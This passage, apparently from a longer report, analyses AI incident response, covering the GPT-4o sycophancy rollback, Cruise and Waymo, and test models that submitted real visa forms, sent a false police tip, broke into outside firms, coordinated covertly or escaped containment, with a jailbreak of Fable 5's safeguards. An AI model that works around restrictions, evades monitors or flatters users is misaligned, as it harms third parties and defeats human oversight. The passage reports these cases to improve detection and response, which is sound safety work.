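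None of this shows that foreseeing hazards and managing incidents are different skills. Testing that would require knowing whether the researchers who understood reward gaming would have made a better decision on 27 June, and they apparently never got the chance. They might have recognised the behaviour at once, or been so used to seeing models cheat that they found it unremarkable.

The May team's reaction would be better evidence. The Stack criticises OpenAI because a team saw the unauthorised access and no decisive action followed. The Next Web writes that the company "knew in late May", but one team's knowledge doesn't mean the company knew in any useful sense. If those employees raised the alarm and nobody responded, the fault lay in escalation. If they thought the behaviour was a curiosity and told no one, they failed to recognise that a new hazard mattered, which is a failure of foresight.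 The messages they sent that week would probably show which of these happened.

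## What do other AI incidents show about recognition and response?

OpenAI's slow reaction in the summer of 2026 is only one case, so the same questions need asking about others. Did people know the hazard category beforehand? Who noticed the problem first, and what delayed action? Was the first diagnosis right, and how long did containment take? The five cases here involve a chatbot, two robotaxi companies, a model that filled in government forms, and a dispute over whether there was an emergency.

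### A flattering update to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed nearly all its checks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The exception was the informal "vibe checks", in which some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off.

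The testers did not say that GPT-4o flattered people, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers elsewhere had measured it in other AI models in 2022. The company also had people studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked flattery. Some people had noticed that something was off and others knew that flattery was a risk, but nobody connected the two in time.

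OpenAI then had to decide whether a vague unease should outweigh good test results, and it launched the update. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was giving the tests more weight than the vibe checks. That seems right, but the A/B test had a more basic flaw, because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery makes people like a model. OpenAI took the good result as reassurance, though it was, if anything, weak evidence of a flattery problem. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the update was too flattering, and that users would approve of 95% of flattering updates but only 60% of others. A good result would then have raised that chance to about 15% (0.095 ÷ 0.635).

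The testers' unease is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't say how often they feel that way. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had complained about all five, managers had some excuse for ignoring the complaints.

The response was fast once the update was out. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

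OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it added that several changes had together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The first explanation was therefore incomplete but roughly right. The omission hardly mattered for containment, because restoring the old version removed every suspect change at once.

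### Cruise and Waymo

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

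The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the incident. At the meeting, Cruise's representatives played the video, or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing that part clearly. The company also kept giving journalists an account that left out the dragging.

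The department learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide two days later. The chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

Cruise's engineers may have judged the danger fairly well. In a recall notice that November, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It was arguably defensible to keep the cars on the road for a few days while engineers looked for a repair, but not to let a regulator believe that the car had simply stopped. Better diagnosis would not have prevented that failure to inform the regulator. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them"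 attitude to regulators.

The dragging looks like a failure of foresight. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, so the designers had treated it as safe. An analyst using a method like STPA, which asks how each command could cause harm, would have had reason to ask what would happen if somebody were under the car. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the analyst would also have asked about hundreds of things that never happened.

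Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a less serious problem three years later, when some of its driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company paused its freeway rides more than once that year but kept driving on city streets.

Waymo's public pauses were better than Cruise's silence, but openness was easier for Waymo because nobody had been hurt and its managers had seen what concealment did to Cruise. Waymo could also stop only part of its service because its problem was on freeways, while Cruise's fault could have appeared on any street. Neither case shows a company catching its own problem in time, since both stopped their cars only after something had gone wrong on the road.

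Pausing can also create risks. In Waymo's own safety studies, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis during a pause will be less safe.

### Visa applications from a test

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had applied for visas. An official said the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all through the public form on the department's website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.

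*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to complete a practice version of the form, but went to the real site after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. Cross writes for a small trade publication, and the official's account doesn't mention the practice page, so this explanation is less certain than the numbers.

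Nobody seems to have noticed the applications at the time. Anthropic found them in late September while reviewing its records, more than a month after the model's last one and about four months after its first. The same search turned up a false tip about an unsolved murder that another model had sent to Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives exact dates for that case, so the delay in detection can be separated from the delay in reporting. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic). The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but most of it, 72 of the 81 days, passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

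The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Whether a person or an automated filter did this, it was the right decision, made without knowledge that an AI model was involved.

Somebody at Anthropic had foreseen at least part of the danger. The instructions for the test that produced the tip prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But a list of banned actions covers only what its writer thinks of, and this one did not forbid sending an ordinary form, which people do on websites every day.

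On 30 July the company disclosed that models under test had broken into three outside companies, "undetected earlier this year" in the words of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). All 19 of the August visa applications came after that announcement. The company already knew about this kind of problem and had just apologised for examples of it, but another test still reached a real website.

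Anthropic had been searching hard, but mainly for intrusions. It found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that a fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September the company reported that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The visa forms came to light within weeks. They don't contradict the report, because Anthropic considers them much less severe, but a reviewer looking for intrusions could easily overlook a model filling in a public form.

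Anthropic classifies most of these cases as forms of "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around the restriction instead of stopping, but it says its view may change. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company contained the problem by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, which works whatever the cause was.

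### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Four months earlier, Anthropic and the US government had disagreed about whether there was an emergency. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anthropic said that one, Claude Mythos 5, could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and gave it only to a few trusted organisations. The other, Claude Fable 5, was for general use and had stronger safeguards to block finding and exploiting such flaws.

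At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from both models. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack.

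Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the method and considered the flaws minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would essentially stop all new releases by the leading companies if the same standard applied to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), later tests supported its claim about other models, since all eight that it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

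The government published less of its reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for what it did. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and somebody had got past them within three days of the launch. On that Friday, officials could not know whether the same method would produce something worse. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually.

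Both sides could have been right, because they seem to have been answering different questions. Anthropic was assessing what the bypass had produced, while officials had reason to worry about what it might produce next. More testing could help show what else it might produce, but the order came before that testing. The order was also certain to disrupt many people, since Anthropic says hundreds of millions had access to the model.

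The restrictions ended in stages. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that the company had agreed to security commitments.

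None of this settled who had been right. Anthropic fixed a bypass that it still regarded as minor, and the government could say that its order had produced better safeguards. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That would support the company's position, but we have only the company's account of what the testers thought.

Anthropic had foreseen the hazard, and said at the launch that no model was likely to resist every bypass. But it and the government had not agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before someone withdrew a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the method. Ordinary software flaws already have a common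 scoring system. A score depends on tests, so the two sides would still need a rule for the first few days, before anyone has run them.

### Where each response went wrong

| Case | Did people know the category? | Who noticed first? | What delayed action? | Was the first diagnosis right? | How long did containment take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes, staff had discussed it | Some testers, vaguely, before launch | Good test results | Mostly | About 5 days from the start of the rollout |
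| Cruise, 2023 | Crashes yes, dragging apparently not | Cruise staff, within hours | Cruise didn't tell regulators plainly | The software's was wrong, the staff's soon right | 24 days to a national pause |
| Waymo, 2026 | Probably, after an earlier freeway pause | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though Waymo paused freeway rides |
| Visa forms, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Anthropic, in a later search | Nobody noticed the applications | Still provisional | About 5 months from the first application |
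| Fable 5, 2026 | Yes, Anthropic had predicted it | Amazon researchers | Little, since the order took effect at once | Disputed | Hours, then 18 days of restrictions |

The clearest pattern, shown in the second column, is that in most of these cases people at the company already knew about the general danger. But whether they knew depends on how broadly the danger is defined. Everyone knew that a robotaxi might hit a pedestrian, but apparently nobody had planned for one that keeps driving with a pedestrian underneath. If the category is as broad as "models do unexpected things on the internet", no incident would count as a surprise.

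The failures had little in common. Anthropic failed to recognise that anything had happened with the visa forms. With GPT-4o, testers recognised that something was wrong, though not what, and the company decided not to act. Cruise's staff knew the facts, and its worst failure was in communicating them to the regulator. Over Fable 5, both sides knew about the bypass within days of the launch but could not agree on how much it mattered.

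These failures need different remedies. A responder with good incident judgement could have done little about the visa forms, because no alert ever reached a responder. At Cruise, a good responder would have found the same facts as everyone else, and then needed the authority or the nerve to state them in a meeting with the regulator. Better judgement would most obviously have helped with the GPT-4o launch, where somebody needed to recognise that users' approval could be a symptom of the fault. Recognising that is closer to hazard foresight, although the person would have had a real model to examine.

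As far as the public record shows, a wrong diagnosis did not prolong any of these events by much, whereas one in July 2026 led OpenAI to restart its tests. The difference may be that restoring an old model, parking a fleet and cutting off the internet all work without anyone knowing the cause, while OpenAI's rebuild left the same agents running. If this is typical, a company that can reliably stop or reverse everything depends less on having highly skilled diagnosticians on call, at least until it wants to switch the system back on.

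### Why these cases can't give rates

The number of failures of each kind in the table doesn't show which kind is more common, because people chose these cases as instructive examples and the public knows about only some incidents.

A made-up example shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose that AI companies have 100 dangerous events in a year. They catch 90 within an hour, and 5% of those become public. The other 10 last for weeks, and 80% of those become public. Outsiders will hear about 12 or 13 events, 64% of which lasted for weeks. Anyone relying on published cases would conclude that the industry responds to incidents poorly, even though companies caught 90% of the events within an hour.

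The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because an event that nobody detects never becomes public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months from May 2025, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. The case became public because the company found the problem and chose to disclose it.

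Companies also differ in what they disclose. Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May 2026, and Google said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny. Google says the model stopped each time. Anthropic disclosed its July break-ins itself, but just over a week after OpenAI admitted to a similar incident. Several disclosures close together may mean that companies have started looking for incidents, and a company that discloses many may simply be searching harder than its rivals.

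Even a company's own count is hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the first search covered only tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, while the wider one included a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely.

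### What incident databases record

The two best-known public collections share these problems. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group them into incidents. Each entry has a title, date, short summary, links to news coverage, and the names of the organisations and people said to have developed the system, used it or been harmed by it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event and labels them by categories such as type of harm, industry and country.

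Neither has a standard field for who first noticed the problem, or when. A summary may include this if a journalist reported it. The dates can also mislead. AI Incident Database's *Claude*, a page listing incidents that involve Anthropic's models, dates one of the break-ins to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, which was months after it happened. A researcher who used that date to measure how long detection took would get zero.

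These databases are still useful for finding cases and for seeing which kinds of harm reach the news. To study judgement, a researcher would need at least four more dates for each incident: when it began, when somebody first saw a sign of it, when somebody with authority heard about it, and when it stopped. They would also need to know what the first person to see a sign thought it was. Companies usually have this information in their chat logs and alert records.

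Warnings from before an incident are even harder to find. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the company had not fully answered several questions. One was whether the three break-ins were the only ones. A fourth, from January, was discovered in August. Another question was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident might happen.

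## Who should staff an AI incident response team, and who should decide?

Companies have to staff their incident teams before anyone has measured whether the same people are good at both hazard foresight and incident judgement. They can divide the two tasks in at least four ways, and the best choice depends on why people fail:

| Arrangement | Explanation that would justify it | Main cost | Likely failure |
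|---|---|---|---|
| One team does both | Setting: one ability serves both tasks | Few extra staff, but less time for foresight | Alerts crowd out work on future dangers, and one wrong assumption spoils both tasks |
| Two separate teams | Skill: different people excel at each | Two sets of staff and managers | Warnings don't reach the people on call |
| Two teams that swap members | Setting: people can learn either task with practice | Months of training, and researchers away from research | People swap back before they have seen enough incidents |
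| A small core that can call in specialists | Organisation: the right people exist, but nobody reaches them | A long rota, or a slower wait for specialists | The core doesn't realise it needs help |

Before COVID-19, Britain's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which assessed future risks and coordinated emergency responses, had both problems of a single team. Preparations for leaving the European Union displaced pandemic planning, and the assumption that a pandemic would be influenza undermined both the risk assessment and the response. But a single team would have helped the shop in the invented example, because the engineer who wrote the March memo would have sat near the responder in September.

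Putting foresight and incident response in separate teams protects time for foresight but makes it more likely that one team won't learn what the other knows. Some OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, and the people who repaired the company's systems in July apparently didn't know about it.

Swapping members should help with that, though it may not turn researchers into expert responders. Suppose a company has 20 serious AI incidents a year and six people take turns leading the response. Each leads about three a year, so a researcher who joins for six months will lead one or two, far short of the long practice Kahneman and Klein thought people need to develop reliable intuition. But the researcher will learn which warnings responders can use and whom to send them to.

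The small core is the safest choice for now because it works tolerably well under all three explanations. It lets specialists contribute what they know without having to run an emergency, and the company loses little if people's abilities turn out not to differ. Its weak point is that responders have to decide when to call for help. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June 2026 that agents were cooperating during a hacking test, but still advised that the test didn't need to stop. Some events should therefore bring in a specialist automatically, even if the responder isn't worried.

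### The roles in a small core

*Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, recommended standing teams dedicated to this work. The shop's Tuesday incident shows what members of such a team would do.

The on-call responder checks that the alert is real, saves the logs and stops whatever is doing damage. He could have let the agent keep recommending refunds while staff approved the payments. That would have prevented most of the losses and let the team keep collecting evidence.

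The responder would have called the incident commander as soon as he needed anyone else's help. She directs the response and doesn't examine the logs herself, but she can improve the diagnosis by making people commit to predictions. If the responder blames Monday's software update, she asks how far the recommended refunds should fall after he reverses it, and by when. If they are still high at noon, the lookup theory is in doubt, and her question has saved the team three hours.

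She would also call two specialists, one in model behaviour and one in security. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that works for US intelligence agencies, sorts 169 AI incidents into intentional failures, such as poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions. Security staff know more about the first kind and alignment researchers about the second. On Tuesday morning the shop doesn't know which kind it has, so she would call both specialists instead of waiting for a diagnosis. The security specialist looks for signs that customers are tricking the agent, while the model behaviour specialist reads a sample of refunds and asks what the agent's training rewarded.

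Another person should have the job of questioning the diagnosis. Telling a team member to play devil's advocate is probably not enough. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups thought more and better when someone really disagreed than when someone only played the part. The challenger should therefore read some of the raw records and write down an explanation before hearing the team's. Last week's incident commander could do this, so the rota wouldn't need another role.

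Finally, a liaison talks to affected parties and the government. OpenAI and Hugging Face shared information about the July break-in almost by accident, and a liaison would make that kind of contact early. The liaison must be able to share technical details before lawyers have agreed on a full account, and to say plainly what the company knows, which Cruise's representatives failed to do after the 2023 crash.

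### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

The power to stop a system should sit lower in the organisation than the power to restart it. A needless stop usually costs hours or days of work, while a premature restart can repeat the incident, as happened when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. A reasonable division would be:

| Decision | Who makes it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent, test or payment function | On-call responder, without asking anyone | Minutes |
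| Stop a whole product or every copy of a model | Incident commander | Within an hour |
| Tell a possible victim | Incident commander, through the liaison | The same day, even if the cause is uncertain |
| Restart | A senior executive who isn't responsible for the delayed project | After hearing the challenger and seeing evidence that the repair works |

In guidance on such incidents published in October 2026, US agencies asked executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart projects, once they know the risks (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). That makes sense for restarts and long pauses, but requiring a responder to brief an executive before stopping a test at 3 a.m. would be dangerous.

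Stopping the whole system can also do harm, especially when the public depends on it. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. Engineers can reduce that problem beforehand by building switches that stop only part of a system, such as one that stops the shop's agent from paying but lets it answer questions.

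Companies can also make some decisions in advance. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios, with software to enforce it. If the policy is to end any test in which an agent reaches the internet, the on-call responder doesn't have to weigh the researchers' deadline against the danger. Such a rule relies on foresight instead of judgement during the incident, so it only covers scenarios that somebody has thought of. The responder still needs discretion to stop tests that go wrong in other ways.

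### How many people the rota needs

If each person is on call one week in six, or almost nine weeks a year, covering one role all year takes 6 people. Keeping both a responder and an incident commander on call at all times therefore takes 12. OpenAI named four kinds of specialist it could have needed for its incident: alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. Covering all four in the same way would add 24 people, for a total of 36.

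Other companies ask more of each person. Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* allows engineers to spend up to a quarter of their time on call, so two roles need only 8 people. The burden depends on how often engineers are called, and one week in four may be tolerable if most of those weeks are quiet.

A rota of 36 people fills six roles at a time. If a week on call takes up half of someone's working time, those roles together use the equivalent of three full-time jobs, plus extra pay for nights and weekends, rather than 36 extra salaries. Finding six people in each field who know enough to help and are willing to be woken is harder than paying for them.

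A long rota also gives each person less experience. If 5 of the company's 20 serious incidents a year need an alignment specialist, each of the six specialists will help with fewer than one a year on average. They may know the science very well but still be slow to find the right logs or unsure who is in charge. Drills can make up for some of this missing experience.

### Cheaper cover

A company could keep one duty specialist on call for all four fields. That takes 6 people instead of 24 and brings the total to 18. The duty specialist can't be an expert in every field, but should recognise when a problem belongs to another field and know whom to phone.

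Another option is a list of specialists who have agreed to answer if they can. If each has a 40% chance of responding within half an hour, the chance that at least one responds is about 95% with six people on the list (1 − 0.6⁶) and 78% with three. If the incident needs all four fields, six names in each give only an 83% chance of reaching at least one specialist in every field. The true figures would be lower because people tend to be away at the same times, such as public holidays.

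A reliable off switch may save more money than either option. If the responder can safely stop the system at night, the alignment specialist can wait until morning to help. Night cover by a specialist matters most where stopping the system would hurt people, or where the damage could continue after the stop, such as when an agent has already passed stolen credentials to somebody else.

Most small organisations can't staff even the two permanent roles. Smaller US government agencies have faced a similar problem. *Situational Awareness and Incident Response*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a programme that lets a larger agency help smaller ones with information security, so that they don't have to pay for the full capability themselves. A trade association or an insurer could offer similar help to companies that use AI agents.

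Sharing would also give responders more practice. If ten shops each have two serious AI incidents a year, a shared team sees 20. If each incident lasts three days and they start at random, a new one has about a 15% chance of beginning while another is under way. A small team could probably manage that much overlap. However, incidents won't start at random if all ten shops use the same model and its developer releases a bad update. The team would then have ten emergencies at once, although diagnosing the problem at one shop might help solve it at all of them.

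Outsiders also don't know each shop's systems and shouldn't control its money, so every shop still needs a contact at the company that supplies its model and someone reachable at any hour who can switch off payments.

### What AI can take over

AI can already do much of the log analysis, as it did for Hugging Face after the July break-in. This reduces the number of specialists a company needs during an incident, but specialists still have to decide what the results mean.

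Companies have gone further in monitoring tests. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the federal guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone. A monitor can share a blind spot with the model it watches, particularly if one company trained both. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

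People can check an AI analysis without repeating it. If an AI system marks 17,000 log entries as harmless, a responder could read 300 of them at random. If none of those were harmful, the responder could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the entries are. But up to 170 entries could still be harmful, and one could be enough to cause a break-in, so the check is better for judging whether the analysis is generally sound than for declaring an incident over.

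### The federal guidance

The October guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" (SI) agents, now the government's preferred term, but their definition is broad enough to include the shop's refund agent.

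They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An event can meet this definition without affecting anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. By these definitions, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May was probably already a control incident.

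The agencies classify an event as a control incident if the AI or computer system is its source and as a cybersecurity incident if the system is its target, so one event can be both. An agent that breaks into another company causes a cybersecurity incident there. If an attacker manipulated the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

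That distinction is useful in a final report but hard to apply during an incident. The shop has a control incident if the refund agent learned to please customers, but mainly a security problem if customers tricked it with hidden commands. The responder doesn't know which is true on Tuesday morning, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July looked at first like ordinary stolen credentials. A company that sends the two kinds of incident to different teams would make the responder diagnose the incident without help.

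On personnel, the agencies recommend that companies:

- agree in advance on warning signs, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses;
- run drills;
- open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents;
- work with independent auditors and evaluators.

The guidance also lists severity scores as an area for future work. Until companies share a scale, each will decide for itself what is serious, and disputes like the one over Claude Fable 5 will be hard to settle.

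Johnson reports that critics also fault OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than on established incident response firms for audits. OpenAI used both kinds of auditor after the July break-in. An investigation of a control incident needs to establish both how intruders moved through the network, which a security firm can do, and what the agents were trying to achieve, which METR and Redwood examined.

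### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI already had a written process when its agents began to misbehave. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers detecting and investigating critical safety incidents, reporting them to outsiders and assigning responsibility for risk. As Quarantelli found with disaster plans, a document like this doesn't ensure a good response.

In its August technical report, OpenAI promised to be more specific about which teams must join each response and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also planned to settle who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

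OpenAI's most concrete change is to page staff at any hour for the most serious alerts from the software that monitors models' reasoning. Those staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company was also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

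This reverses the burden of proof, which should help a tired responder facing an impatient colleague. It might not have stopped the test on 27 June, because the staff on call could have called that alert a false positive once they had traced it to a hacking test. They would have had more difficulty dismissing the planned rule on coordination between agents, because they had found the message board.

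The 30-minute rule could also become less effective over time. Suppose responders get ten serious alerts a week and can't clear three of them in time. They will pause something about 150 times a year, and researchers who keep losing work will press them to clear alerts faster. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone review a sample of cleared alerts each month.

The company also paused larger parts of its work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for their results, for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a reason besides the break-in: early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.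 Executives had weeks to consider that evidence, so we can learn little from the pause about how quickly OpenAI could stop a model in an emergency.

On 20 September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company enforced that rule, staff who wanted to restart training would have to show why doing so was safe, and responders wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous.

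According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November a central system could halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet. A fast switch would have made little difference in the first five and a half hours on 19 July, because responders had not yet begun to stop the tests. It could have helped a lot afterwards, when OpenAI took days to find and shut down every version of the prototype's family.

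In August 2026, OpenAI also reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, which studied whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. That needn't mean less safety work, since *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same month that the company was shifting resources towards safety. If the team's members now work alongside the people who train and secure models, they may be able to apply their knowledge to an incident sooner. The danger, as with any single team, is that nobody will have time for hazards that haven't come up in current projects.

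### What a government unit could do

A government could put forecasting and response in the same unit. Reports of real incidents would improve its forecasts, and responders would know which new dangers to look for. But emergencies always seem more urgent, so they could crowd out forecasting. In July 2022 Britain split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into one unit for crises and another for long-term resilience, which gives the long-term work some protection. The National Warning Office that Clarke and Eddy proposed would concentrate on warnings. Few officials understand AI models well, though, so two separate units might compete for the same people. For AI, a single unit with some staff whom managers can't reassign during a crisis may work better.

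In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risks from AI that escapes human control. They focus on failures of oversight that could be catastrophic, a narrower group than the control incidents in the federal guidance. Such protocols are worth having, but a government also needs people who can carry them out.

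A government that receives incident reports can't necessarily respond to them. An office that reads reports during working hours can count incidents and spot trends, but to help at any hour it would need at least 12 people who understand AI models, the same number a company needs to keep two roles staffed around the clock. It would also depend on the developer, which holds the logs and is usually the only one that can shut the model down.

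Existing plans for responding to cyberattacks only partly fit AI incidents. In a draft national plan, CISA (2024) divides the work into protecting affected systems, dealing with the threat, providing intelligence and the affected organisation's own response, and adds that no plan can be a step-by-step manual because every incident is different. The source of an ordinary attack is a criminal or a foreign government that wants to hide, whereas the source of a control incident may be a well-known company that has the best evidence and is willing to share it, but hasn't realised that its own agents are responsible.

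A government could therefore connect reports from different companies better than any one company could. Hugging Face cut off its intruders on 13 July, eight days after OpenAI found that someone had taken over an internal service. If both had reported promptly to the same office, an official might have noticed the similarity, and OpenAI might have stopped its tests up to six days earlier. But the official would have had to spot the similarity among many unrelated reports, and Hugging Face had already suffered the break-in.

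Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie reporting requirements to public purposes. The purpose affects what a company should send and when. A warning to other possible victims is most useful within hours, even if half of it turns out to be wrong. A report meant to reveal trends can wait for a proper diagnosis. If officials ask for both in one form, companies will probably delay the warning until their lawyers approve the diagnosis.

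### Who helps the victims?

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the federal guidance neglects the organisations that AI agents harm and leaves them dangerously exposed. However, the agencies didn't ignore victims. The practices listed in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Companies are also supposed to open a channel for outside reports.

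But these practices are for developers, and a victim may not know which developer to contact. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in, so it would have had no reason to use even an excellent reporting channel at OpenAI. It would be better if victims could send technical details to a single address, and officials there could ask every major developer to check its logs.

They also need help stopping an attack before anyone has identified its source. CISA's guidance for these defenders calls for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A small company with nobody on call at weekends will struggle to follow this guidance, since even Hugging Face's security team took from Saturday to Monday to cut the agents off.

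## How can people be selected, trained and tested for each kind of judgement?

Researchers have tested several ways of selecting and training people for these kinds of judgement, but they have mostly measured substitutes for the real task, such as forecasting scores or agreement with a panel of experts.

### Training for foresight

The best experimental evidence on forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some volunteers to a course on probability and gave others no training. The course took less than an hour and covered common biases, averaging independent estimates, and starting from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Over the four years of the tournament, the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% lower than those of untrained forecasters. The analysis included only people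 who attempted more than 30 questions.

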